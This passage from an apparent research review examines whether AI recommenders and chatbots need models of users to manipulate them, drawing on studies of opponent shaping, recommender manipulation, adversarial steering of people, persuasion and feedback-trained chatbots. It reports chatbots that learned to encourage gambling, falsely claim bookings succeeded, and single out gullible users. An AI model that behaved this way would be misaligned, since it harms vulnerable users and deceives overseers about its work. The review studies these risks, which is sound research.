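An agent could pass the test in the toy example with a list of 16 answers, one for each k from 0 to 15. It would show a sensational item for 0, 1 and 2, and a calm one for the rest. Selection could produce this list by discarding agents that bet badly. The list reflects the 20% estimate, but nothing in the agent calculates it or predicts what will happen to a user. Similarly, a Q-learner could arrive at the 30-day schedule from rewards alone. Its stopping day would reflect the range from 12.5% to 25%, even though it had never estimated the chance.

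Thobani argues that a real internal model must make predictions that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring, for example, corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the wheel, so a person could read the height off the spring. But the spring isn't a model in this sense, because it doesn't use the correspondence to predict anything and can't simulate the ground ahead.

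*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a broader usage, in which researchers apply "world model" to predictors, simulators and video generators, and even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. On that usage, a feed that has learned which serials bring people back contains a partial model of its users. But this doesn't show that the feed chose the serials because it predicted their effect, which deliberate steering requires.

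The best reason to expect general agents to use their models is that no agent could store a separate answer for every possible goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, and still exponentially if each goal offers only two alternatives. An agent that handles goals it has never met probably computes its answers from shared knowledge about the environment, and the distinction between containing a model and using one then matters much less in practice. This argument is about memory and generalisation, though, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

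Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know more than its choices reveal, for instance because it plans badly. Its choices therefore can't prove that it lacks an accurate model either. If a feed's policy shows only that the probability of hooking is above 1.6%, the feed may have no estimate of that probability or a very accurate one.

### Which systems need the model

The theorem applies most directly to a system that can pursue many different goals about the same users. Suppose a company can instruct an agent to make one person visit daily, get another to stop watching late at night, and choose whichever of two habits it is more likely to instil in a third. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on long instructions of this kind, and the users are stable enough, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of how they change.

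A feed that maximises total engagement can exploit its users without a model of them, and so can a ranking model that a company selects by A/B test. Each needs only behaviour that falls on the right side of a threshold, which trial and error can find. This holds even if the system is good at other tasks. By Nayebi's principle, an agent that excels at writing software and booking travel must model code and timetables, but it doesn't have to model how its users change unless success at those tasks depends on how they change.

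## Steering another learner with and without a model of how it learns

A system that can exploit users without a model of how they change may still do so faster or more profitably with one. The most direct comparisons come from games between learning programs, because researchers have built systems with and without such models for these games and can rerun the other player's learning as often as they like. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines *shaping* as acting to manipulate how another player learns and then behaves. The other player corresponds to a recommender's user.

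### Predicting the other player's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that gives a learner an explicit model of its opponent's learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A *naive* learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the other player would never change. LOLA instead raises

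V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the other player's predicted next update, and the learning rate η sets its size. The update depends on θ₁, so LOLA adjusts θ₁ partly to influence what the other player learns.

LOLA's prediction is correct only if the other player is a naive learner that follows the gradient of its own reward. LOLA also needs that player's parameters, reward function and learning rate, and it predicts only one update ahead.

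An invented example shows how much LOLA's short horizon matters. Suppose a feed sends notifications of intensity x, and each week a user's habit y moves a tenth of the way towards x. The feed's weekly reward is 3y − x²/2, because habits bring visits but notifications annoy people. A feed that treats y as fixed sets x to 0. LOLA also includes the 0.1x that this week's notifications add to the habit, which adds 0.3x to the reward, so it sets x to 0.3. In the long run the habit catches up with x, and the weekly reward settles at 3x − x²/2. LOLA's choice then yields 0.855, less than a fifth of the 4.5 from the best choice, x = 3, even though its model of the user dynamics is exactly right.

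Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose repeatedly whether to cooperate or defect and can respond to the previous round. Each gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners nearly always ended up defecting and averaged −1.98. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against a naive learner, LOLA got −1.28 and its opponent got −1.54.

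LOLA worked less well when its model of the other learner was less accurate. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. Each coin earns a point for the player who takes it, but a player loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Pairs of LOLA learners with access to each other's exact parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When the LOLA learners had to estimate the parameters from each other's moves, they took their own colour only about 60% of the time.

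### Treating a whole learning run as one game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, dropped the prediction altogether. Their method, M-FOS, plays a larger game in which each move is a choice of policy:

1. The opponent starts with a random policy.
2. M-FOS chooses a policy, the two play, and the opponent updates by its own learning rule.
3. M-FOS sees the policies that both players just used and chooses its next one.
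4. After 100 updates the run ends, and training favours the choices that led to a high total reward over the whole run.

M-FOS never receives the opponent's learning rule. In the feed example, its approach amounts to trying different intensities for 100 weeks each and keeping the one with the highest total, which would be about 2.7.

The table gives the average reward per round against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. M-MAML is another method that Lu and colleagues built for comparison.

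| Method | Knowledge of the opponent's learning | Its reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | None | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Correct rule, one update ahead | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | Correct rule, 100 updates ahead | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | None, but sees the current policy | −0.51 | −2.14 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the opponent had become cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortionate policy and defection. The opponent's updates lagged behind these switches, so the opponent scored below the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

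Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA did worse because it looks only one step ahead. That can't be the whole explanation, because M-MAML looks 100 updates ahead and barely improves on LOLA. M-MAML chooses only its starting policy and then learns naively, whereas M-FOS can respond after every update. No method in the table combines a correct model of the other learner with a long horizon and a free choice of policy at each step. A method that did should do at least as well as M-FOS if it could search its options properly, so these results don't show that a model is useless.

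M-FOS also observed the opponent's exact policy after each update in this game. In the Coin Game, it observed only the effects of the opponent's past moves. It still scored about 44 to the opponent's −25, while two ordinary learners scored about 4 each.

### Language models as shapers

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a test of model-free shaping with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2. Both copies were trained with reinforcement learning to choose moves in simple games. One copy, the opponent, updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games, and its reward was the total from all five. The shaper's prompt described the game and included the last round and a running count of earlier outcomes, but it did not describe how the opponent learned.

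In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and got 1.00 each per round. A shaper got 3.96 and its opponent got 0.10. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, then reduced it further. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a summary of all the moves in the current game, it did not become a shaper. The extra information was therefore not enough without a reward that covered several of the opponent's updates.

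Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a smaller reward. Ordinary learners usually chose hares and averaged 1.30, whereas a shaper and its opponent each got 3.96.

Each test used a shaper and an opponent that had trained together, so the results don't show that a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained with. "Model-free" describes only the training method. The language model had been trained on a great deal of text before the games began, and may already have represented something about how players respond to being exploited.

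### A wrong model compared with no model

Performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, allows a more exact comparison. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how to find the predictor with the lowest error after people have responded to it. Their method works even if its model of those responses is wrong:

1. Deploy a varied set of predictors and record what happens under each.
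2. Fit a simple model of how outcomes depend on the predictor.
3. Choose the predictor that would do best if the model were true.

They illustrate this with a coin whose true chance of landing heads is 0.5 + 0.05θ + 0.3θ², where θ is the prediction. The model, however, is a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With unlimited data from evenly spread predictions, the best fit is β = 0.275. The table compares the resulting prediction with two others.

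| Method | Prediction | True chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on outcomes, ignoring influence | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.222 |
| Plug-in with the straight-line model | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.200 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.150 |

The best predictor makes heads much more likely, and so easier to predict. The wrong model captures about a third of the possible improvement, and more data would not help it capture the rest. But for a coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², the same straight-line model gives a prediction within 0.001 of the best one.

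Lin and Zrnic prove that the plug-in method's excess error, compared with the best predictor, is at most

c × M + Õ(1/√n)

M measures how wrong the model remains with unlimited data, c is a constant, and n is the number of observations. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If 10% of people respond unpredictably and the model is right about everyone else, the model's misspecification, measured as a difference between probability distributions, is at most 0.1. Model-free search has no such fixed error, but the method that Lin and Zrnic use for comparison improves only at the rate

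Õ(n^(−1/(d+1)))

where d is the number of adjustable parameters in the predictor. With one parameter, the two rates are the same. Halving the part of the error that shrinks with data always takes about four times as many observations with a model. Without one, it takes 64 times as many for five parameters and 2,048 times as many for ten.

Model-free search eventually does better than a method that relies on an inaccurate model, but this can take a very long time. If we set all the constants to 1 and the model's fixed error to 0.05, model-free search with five parameters needs 64 million observations before its guaranteed bound on error falls to 0.05. These guarantees apply to particular algorithms, and others might do better. Lin and Zrnic's simulations included problems with five and ten parameters. In them, the plug-in method quickly reached a level of error that depended on how wrong its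 model was, while model-free methods that took the influence into account improved slowly.

This is consistent with the toy user result, where a 30-day A/B test needed only about ten people in each group to compare two fixed policies. A model reduces the data needed most when a system has to search a large space of policies, because the system can use the model to predict the results of one policy from the results of another.

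The plug-in method still needs some idea of how people respond. Lin and Zrnic acknowledge that it may be of little use when the designer knows almost nothing about this, though they doubt any existing method would do well then.

### Influencing people from recorded games

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a model-free learner on real people. *Offline* reinforcement learning learns from recorded behaviour without trying anything out during training. The recordings showed pairs of people playing a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Twenty games followed the normal rules, and in five others one player also had a private incentive to put ingredients on counters.

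They then changed the task so that a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate near its partner, who in one game dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this tactic, but some people had put plates on counters and others had picked up nearby plates. The agent had no explicit model of its partner and combined these actions through its value function, which credited the first with the reward that followed the second.

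A second experiment added a model of the partner. A neural network, trained to predict what would happen next in the game, read the partner's recent behaviour and summarised their current strategy in a few numbers. In this task, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes instead. It earned noticeably more than an agent that received the same history without separate training in prediction. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, all the agents did about equally well, which suggests that the better ones succeeded by changing what people did.

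The added network estimated what the partner was currently doing but did not forecast how each possible action would change the partner's strategy, so the value function still had to learn the effect of blocking. A simpler system could already influence the partner, and this partial model improved that influence. The evidence comes from ten participants and one game in which people react within seconds. In the second experiment, one of the recorded players knew about the tomato bonus and had a reason to influence the other, so the recordings probably contained more useful examples than ordinary logs would.

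### Trials, repetition and changing targets

Hong and colleagues' agent needed only a few dozen recorded games, but most model-free shapers need far more experience. Each batch of M-FOS's training contained 4,096 runs of 100 opponent updates, or about 410,000 updates. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the experience that a simplified version of M-FOS needs. The bound grows exponentially with the number of players and with the number of states and actions in the game. In matching pennies, a simple game of guessing heads or tails, it rises 16-fold for every extra step of history that the shaper uses. Training took roughly 4,000 episodes with two steps and 65,000 with three, but about 65,000 again with four. The simplified version also estimates how opponents respond to each policy, so these figures don't purely measure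 how much experience a shaper needs without a model.

A large platform can run many trials at the same time on different users, and 4,000 people is a small experiment for a service with millions. But running trials in parallel doesn't make each one shorter. If a user's habits change once a day, 100 updates take more than three months. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) used trials of 1,000 updates in games with three to five players, which would take almost three years at that pace. Its model-free shaper raised the players' combined reward more than LOLA did in most games, but both methods lost their advantage over naive learning as the number of players grew.

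Someone steering a particular learner cannot practise on a copy of it. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study a mediator that guides learners by offering them extra rewards and gets only one run with the real learners. The mediator starts with a set of candidate models of how the learners learn. By practising on simulations of all of them, it learns a strategy that adapts to the real learners' responses during the run. It therefore doesn't need repeated runs with the real learners, but the guarantees assume that one of the candidate models is correct.

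LOLA models every opponent as a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. Correcting this error doesn't necessarily help. Foerster and colleagues built a second-order version that anticipates LOLA's updates, but it scored −1.17 against LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, worse than ordinary LOLA's −1.04. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of learners to predict each other's updates consistently. Learning then converged for a wider range of learning rates, but the learners still behaved as if they could shape each other without having to adapt themselves.

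M-FOS doesn't assume a learning rule for its opponent, so Lu and colleagues could retrain it with LOLA as the opponent. The result depended on how they trained it. With an evolutionary algorithm, M-FOS got −0.73 and LOLA got −2.09. With a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS got −1.03 and LOLA got −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

The same trade-off appears if the users of the notification feed change. Suppose they start to ignore any intensity above 1, so that their habit moves towards x or 1, whichever is lower. At its old setting of 3, the feed now loses 1.5 a week. A system that compares whole runs needs many more weeks of trials, but it then finds that 1 is the best setting and earns 2.5 a week. Another system uses a model in which habits settle at a fixed fraction of x. At intensity 3 it observes a habit of 1, infers a fraction of one third, and quickly moves to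 the best setting, 1. At intensity 1 it again observes a habit of 1, so it infers a fraction of 1 and goes back to 3. If it always refits the model to its latest data, it will switch between the two settings indefinitely.

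## Whether knowing more about people makes influence stronger

Experiments with people are shorter and noisier than games between learning programs. Most persuasion experiments also vary only the system's knowledge of fixed facts about a person, such as age or political party, whereas deliberate steering requires a model of how the person reacts as a conversation goes on.

### Rankers that know more about simulated users

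Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a simulation framework called Mirror to find out whether better recommenders gain clicks by understanding users or by exploiting them. Each evaluation has three stages:

1. Simulated users score every item, one at a time, before any recommender can influence them. The items with the highest scores count as a user's favourites.
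2. A recommender trains on clicks that an earlier strategy collected from these users, then serves the same users.
3. Mirror compares what users clicked with what they initially favoured.

Mirror has two metrics of its own. The *Manipulation Score* compares a list with the same items ranked by the user's initial preferences. If C is the list's click rate, F is the share of clicks that fall on favourites, and C₀ and F₀ are the values for the comparison ranking, the score is

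exp( max(0, (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F)) + max(0, (C − C₀)/(C + C₀)) )

A score of 1 means no measured manipulation. *Preference Shift* compares a user's ranked favourites before and after a series of recommendations, and ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap.

In the simplest experiment, a traveller prefers a fast, expensive option to a slow, cheap one. The list also includes a decoy that is slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap option. If the favourite comes first, it gets 50% of the clicks. If the cheap option and its decoy come first, the favourite's share drops to 24% and total clicks rise by about 3%. Most of the drop in share is due to position, because simulated users look at the third place only 60% of the time. In a list without a decoy, moving the favourite to the bottom lowers its share almost as much but does not increase total clicks.

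The other three experiments compared rankers that use different amounts of information. Two of the experiments simulated users with neural networks trained on real logs, from web search in one and an online game in the other. The third used hand-written rules in which users have limited time and their interest in ten topics changes with what they see.

| Simulated users | Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites |
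|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Scores each document separately | 20.1% | 74.7% |
| Web search | Considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| Web search | Knows the simulated users exactly | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| Ten topics | Ignores recent clicks | 37.3% | 52.8% |
| Ten topics | Uses recent clicks | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Ten topics | Plans ahead | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| Online game | Ignores recent clicks | 46.4% | 69.7% |
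| Online game | Uses recent clicks | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Online game | Learned by reinforcement on these users | 55.2% | 56.8% |

In all three settings, the ranker with more information got slightly more clicks, and a smaller share of them fell on favourites. It did not plan, because it only learned to predict clicks. Its behaviour depended heavily on the strategy that collected its training data. In the topics experiment, half the data came from the planner, and the ranker that used recent clicks came close to matching the planner's results. In the game experiment, when most of the data came from a strategy that followed users' initial preferences, the rankers that ignored recent clicks instead got more clicks and shifted preferences more. Extra information therefore strengthened influence mainly when the training data already contained manipulation to copy.

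Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but all their users were simulated, even when the simulation was trained on real logs. In the web-search experiment, the recommender that "knows the users exactly" tried every order of five documents and chose the one that would get the most clicks from the neural network simulating the users. Some of its gain may come from errors in that network that real people would not share. The web-search results also concern choices within a single list, so they don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

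The measure of lasting change is hard to interpret too. In the game experiment, even the strategy that always followed initial preferences produced a Preference Shift of 0.65. One type of ranker produced 0.758 without recent clicks and 0.766 with them, so recent clicks added very little. No real person could score a whole catalogue without getting tired or changing their mind along the way. Mirror also counts any click outside the initial favourites against the recommender, even if the user will be glad to have found the item.

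### Steering people through a learned imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a learned model is good enough to steer real people. They recorded people doing a task normally and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, which controlled part of the task, against this network, and tested the adversary on new participants. The network predicts how people's choices respond to their experience, so it is a model of user dynamics, though only over a single session.

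| Task | People who trained the network | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the adversary's target 70% of the time |
| Pressing a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with shapes in random order |
| Trust game, adversary maximises its own earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more than a partner who repaid at random |
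| Trust game, adversary aims for equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings than with a random partner |

In the squares task, participants made 100 choices between two squares and learned after each one whether it had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not steer people by giving its target square more rewards. It gave the target a run of rewards early, then assigned rewards to the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose it and collect them.

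In the trust game, the participant receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any number of them to the adversary. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the adversary decides how much to return. The adversary that maximised its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

The adversary in the key-pressing task chose the order of the shapes with no information about the individual participant, not even their responses. Its effect therefore came entirely from a model of how people in general lose concentration. The effect was modest, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

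The clearest evidence on model accuracy comes from the squares task, in which the adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time but people only 70%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose data trained the network may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that never arose in the normal task, and that the network predicts poorly in those situations.

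An adversary with the wrong model did much worse. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to exploit a simple Q-learning program, which it steered to the target about 73% of the time. Against the network that imitated people, it succeeded only 58.1% of the time. Its effect above 50% was less than a third of that achieved by the adversary trained on that network. The adversary trained on the human imitation reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. Both of these mismatched tests were simulations.

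A model that matches people's behavior can still be very small. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan) lists ten recurrent units for the network that imitated people in the squares task and three for the one in the trust game.

The squares task may not have needed a fitted model at all. The task comes from a competition that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched to compare quantitative models of choice with psychological principles. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. Its hand-written rule rewarded the target square in a predictable pattern, stopped the pattern whenever the participant tried the other square,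 and restarted it when they came back. The 262 participants who met this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The two experiments recruited different people, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives no sign that the fitted network was better.

The rule beat every other entry in the competition, including those built on quantitative models. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) nevertheless concludes that quantitative models were the most successful approach. This conclusion may refer to a different part of the contest, where entries had to fix all their rewards in advance. Those entries depended more on prediction because they could not react to the participant, while the hand-written rule could react to every choice. The rule also contained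 a theory of how people respond, though the theory came from psychologists rather than from data the system had learned from.

### Facts about the person

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots are much larger, but most of them vary a simpler kind of knowledge. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

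Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine other facts such as age and party, and used the same information to choose among possible replies. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

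| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods combined | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in training the model | 1.59 |
| A prompt to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

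The effect of personalisation is real but small, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64 points. No single method of personalisation gained more than one point. A model trained with slightly less than twice the computation would be expected to gain about as much as personalisation adds. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and differ in OpenAI's further training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

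Personalisation may add little because the most effective approach works on most people. Models persuaded more when they made more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Two more claims would therefore add more than using everything the model knew about the person. The claims didn't have to be right. When told to argue with facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

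Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, initially reported a much stronger result for personalisation. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes, arguing a side chosen at random. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's view were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. Against GPT-4 without the details, the odds were 22% higher than against a human without them, a difference that chance could explain. Human opponents did no better with the details than without.

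The 81% figure combines the effect of debating GPT-4 with the effect of personalisation. Isolating personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

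The two studies are compatible, because Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, too few to tell a small effect from none or from a large one. The settings also differed in ways that could make personal facts more useful in the debates. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present much evidence. Participants argued an assigned side, so they revealed less about their own views than people do in ordinary conversation. Neither study tested whether these differences mattered.

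Smaller studies have mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological traits were effective in marketing, politics and health. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* cites research that found little advantage in tailoring single political messages to demographic groups. There is also less evidence than public worry suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalisation.

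A message based on wrong information about someone can be less persuasive than one based on none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. A system that is unsure about someone may therefore do better, on average, with a generic message. But the effects could be larger than average for a few vulnerable people, whom a chatbot trained on approval might learn to single out.

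### Predicting what a reply will do

A system can have a person's age and party without being able to predict which reply would change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested something closer to a model of how a user's beliefs change. They trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person's belief would move. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the belief most. This is deliberate steering, even when the predictor has no information about the person beyond what they have written in the chat.

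The method raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so the predictor had less to choose from. For those models, predicting belief change added only slightly more than personalisation did on average.

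Hackenburg and colleagues compared this with training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Imitation doesn't require predicting how anyone will change, and it added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. This favours the view that modelling how people will change makes influence stronger. But it is a weak test of selected-for influence, because the models copied successful conversations only once, whereas A/B tests or reinforcement learning would keep testing the results and building on them. Imitation also copies the parts of successful conversations that had no effect.

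The predictor forecast only a rating given at the end of a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect, but nobody trained the predictor to distinguish replies with lasting effects from those that people soon forget.

### Persuaders that must find out for themselves

How useful it is to know about a person also depends on how that person makes decisions. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target initially lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Learning two particular facts would make the persuader's proposal the target's best choice, but a target who learned everything would choose a different one. In one condition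 the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, did much better if it could see the target's knowledge and values. It succeeded in 65% of games with this information, but in only 6% when it had to ask for it, below the 10% that Moore and colleagues set as chance. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games with the information and 29% when they had to ask. When it had to ask, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed about twice as many facts. Disclosing more works badly if the target must not learn everything.

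Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people who were paid to choose according to assigned values. When persuaders couldn't see what these people knew and valued, o3 now succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. Seeing this information made no detectable difference to either. People can respond to rhetoric and may volunteer what they know, so a persuader can succeed with them without working out their beliefs. However, the comparison for o3 includes only 43 games without the information and 35 with it, too few to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points. Moore and colleagues also excluded 182 games because the targets' initial choices didn't fit their assigned values.

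A chatbot could use live signals from the body to learn things that a person doesn't volunteer. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measures of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. When participants didn't know the chatbot had these measures, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with them and 2.33 without them. Across all conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those with the measures and 26% of those without.

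These effects are large for such a crude measure, but the study can't show that knowledge of the person caused them. Whenever Wei and colleagues switched the signals on, they also told the chatbot to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been more persuasive whatever the readings were. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate would have tested whether accuracy mattered.

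## Chatbots trained on user approval

Most of the chatbots in those experiments were instructed or trained to persuade. Commercial chatbots usually aren't, but companies train them partly on whether people approve of their replies. This is a form of selection, like training a video feed to show more cliffhangers because viewers keep coming back. But a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be able to tell from a message that someone is lonely or easily led, and reason about what to say to them. When training rewards a manipulative reply, it may therefore strengthen the model's use of predictions about the user, or a habit that involves no such predictions.

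Companies usually train chatbots on people's rankings of possible replies, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The rankings often come from paid annotators, and a *reward model* learns from them how to score replies. They can also train on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from user feedback when harmful replies can win approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

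1. The chatbot talks with simulated users, each of whom brings a different problem or request.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

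KTO suits this kind of feedback because it needs only single replies labelled good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same message. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | Chatbot replies | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 2 | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to put the user off booking |
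| Advice | 2 | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | 1 | The user asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, the chatbot was almost harmless except in some of the advice conversations. When harmful replies could win every user's approval, which Williams and colleagues call *gameable* feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

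KTO relies on random differences between replies rather than a search for manipulative strategies. If slightly more indulgent replies get better ratings, each round of training makes them more common. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot has no later behaviour to influence. In the advice setting, the chatbot's first reply can change what the user does, and another model then estimates how likely the user is to take the risk. Users who take it tend to have a good experience, which can raise their next rating. Training averages the ratings from both turns, so it can credit the first reply with later approval even if the chatbot never predicted what the user would do.

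Williams and colleagues call all this "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as to their preferences or values.

### Singling out the users who can be exploited

In real therapy-like conversations, many people would probably rate honest advice above encouragement of a habit they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with users who gave reliable feedback. The chatbot received a short profile of each user that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and to behave appropriately with the rest.

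An invented example shows why recognising these users matters. Suppose a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If 2% of users are gameable and the chatbot can't tell who they are, giving everyone the harmful reply lowers the average rating by 2.88 points. If it can tell, it can give the harmful reply only to them, which raises the average by 0.06 points. A gain that small would barely show in a company's overall statistics.

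The chatbot needs to recognise who will reward a harmful reply, but it doesn't have to predict how the reply will change them. In another version of the experiment, the two kinds of profile differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red. Liking red doesn't make a person easy to exploit, so the chatbot can only have learned the connection from the ratings. It learned faster than when the profiles described people as gullible, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the chatbot more careful at first.

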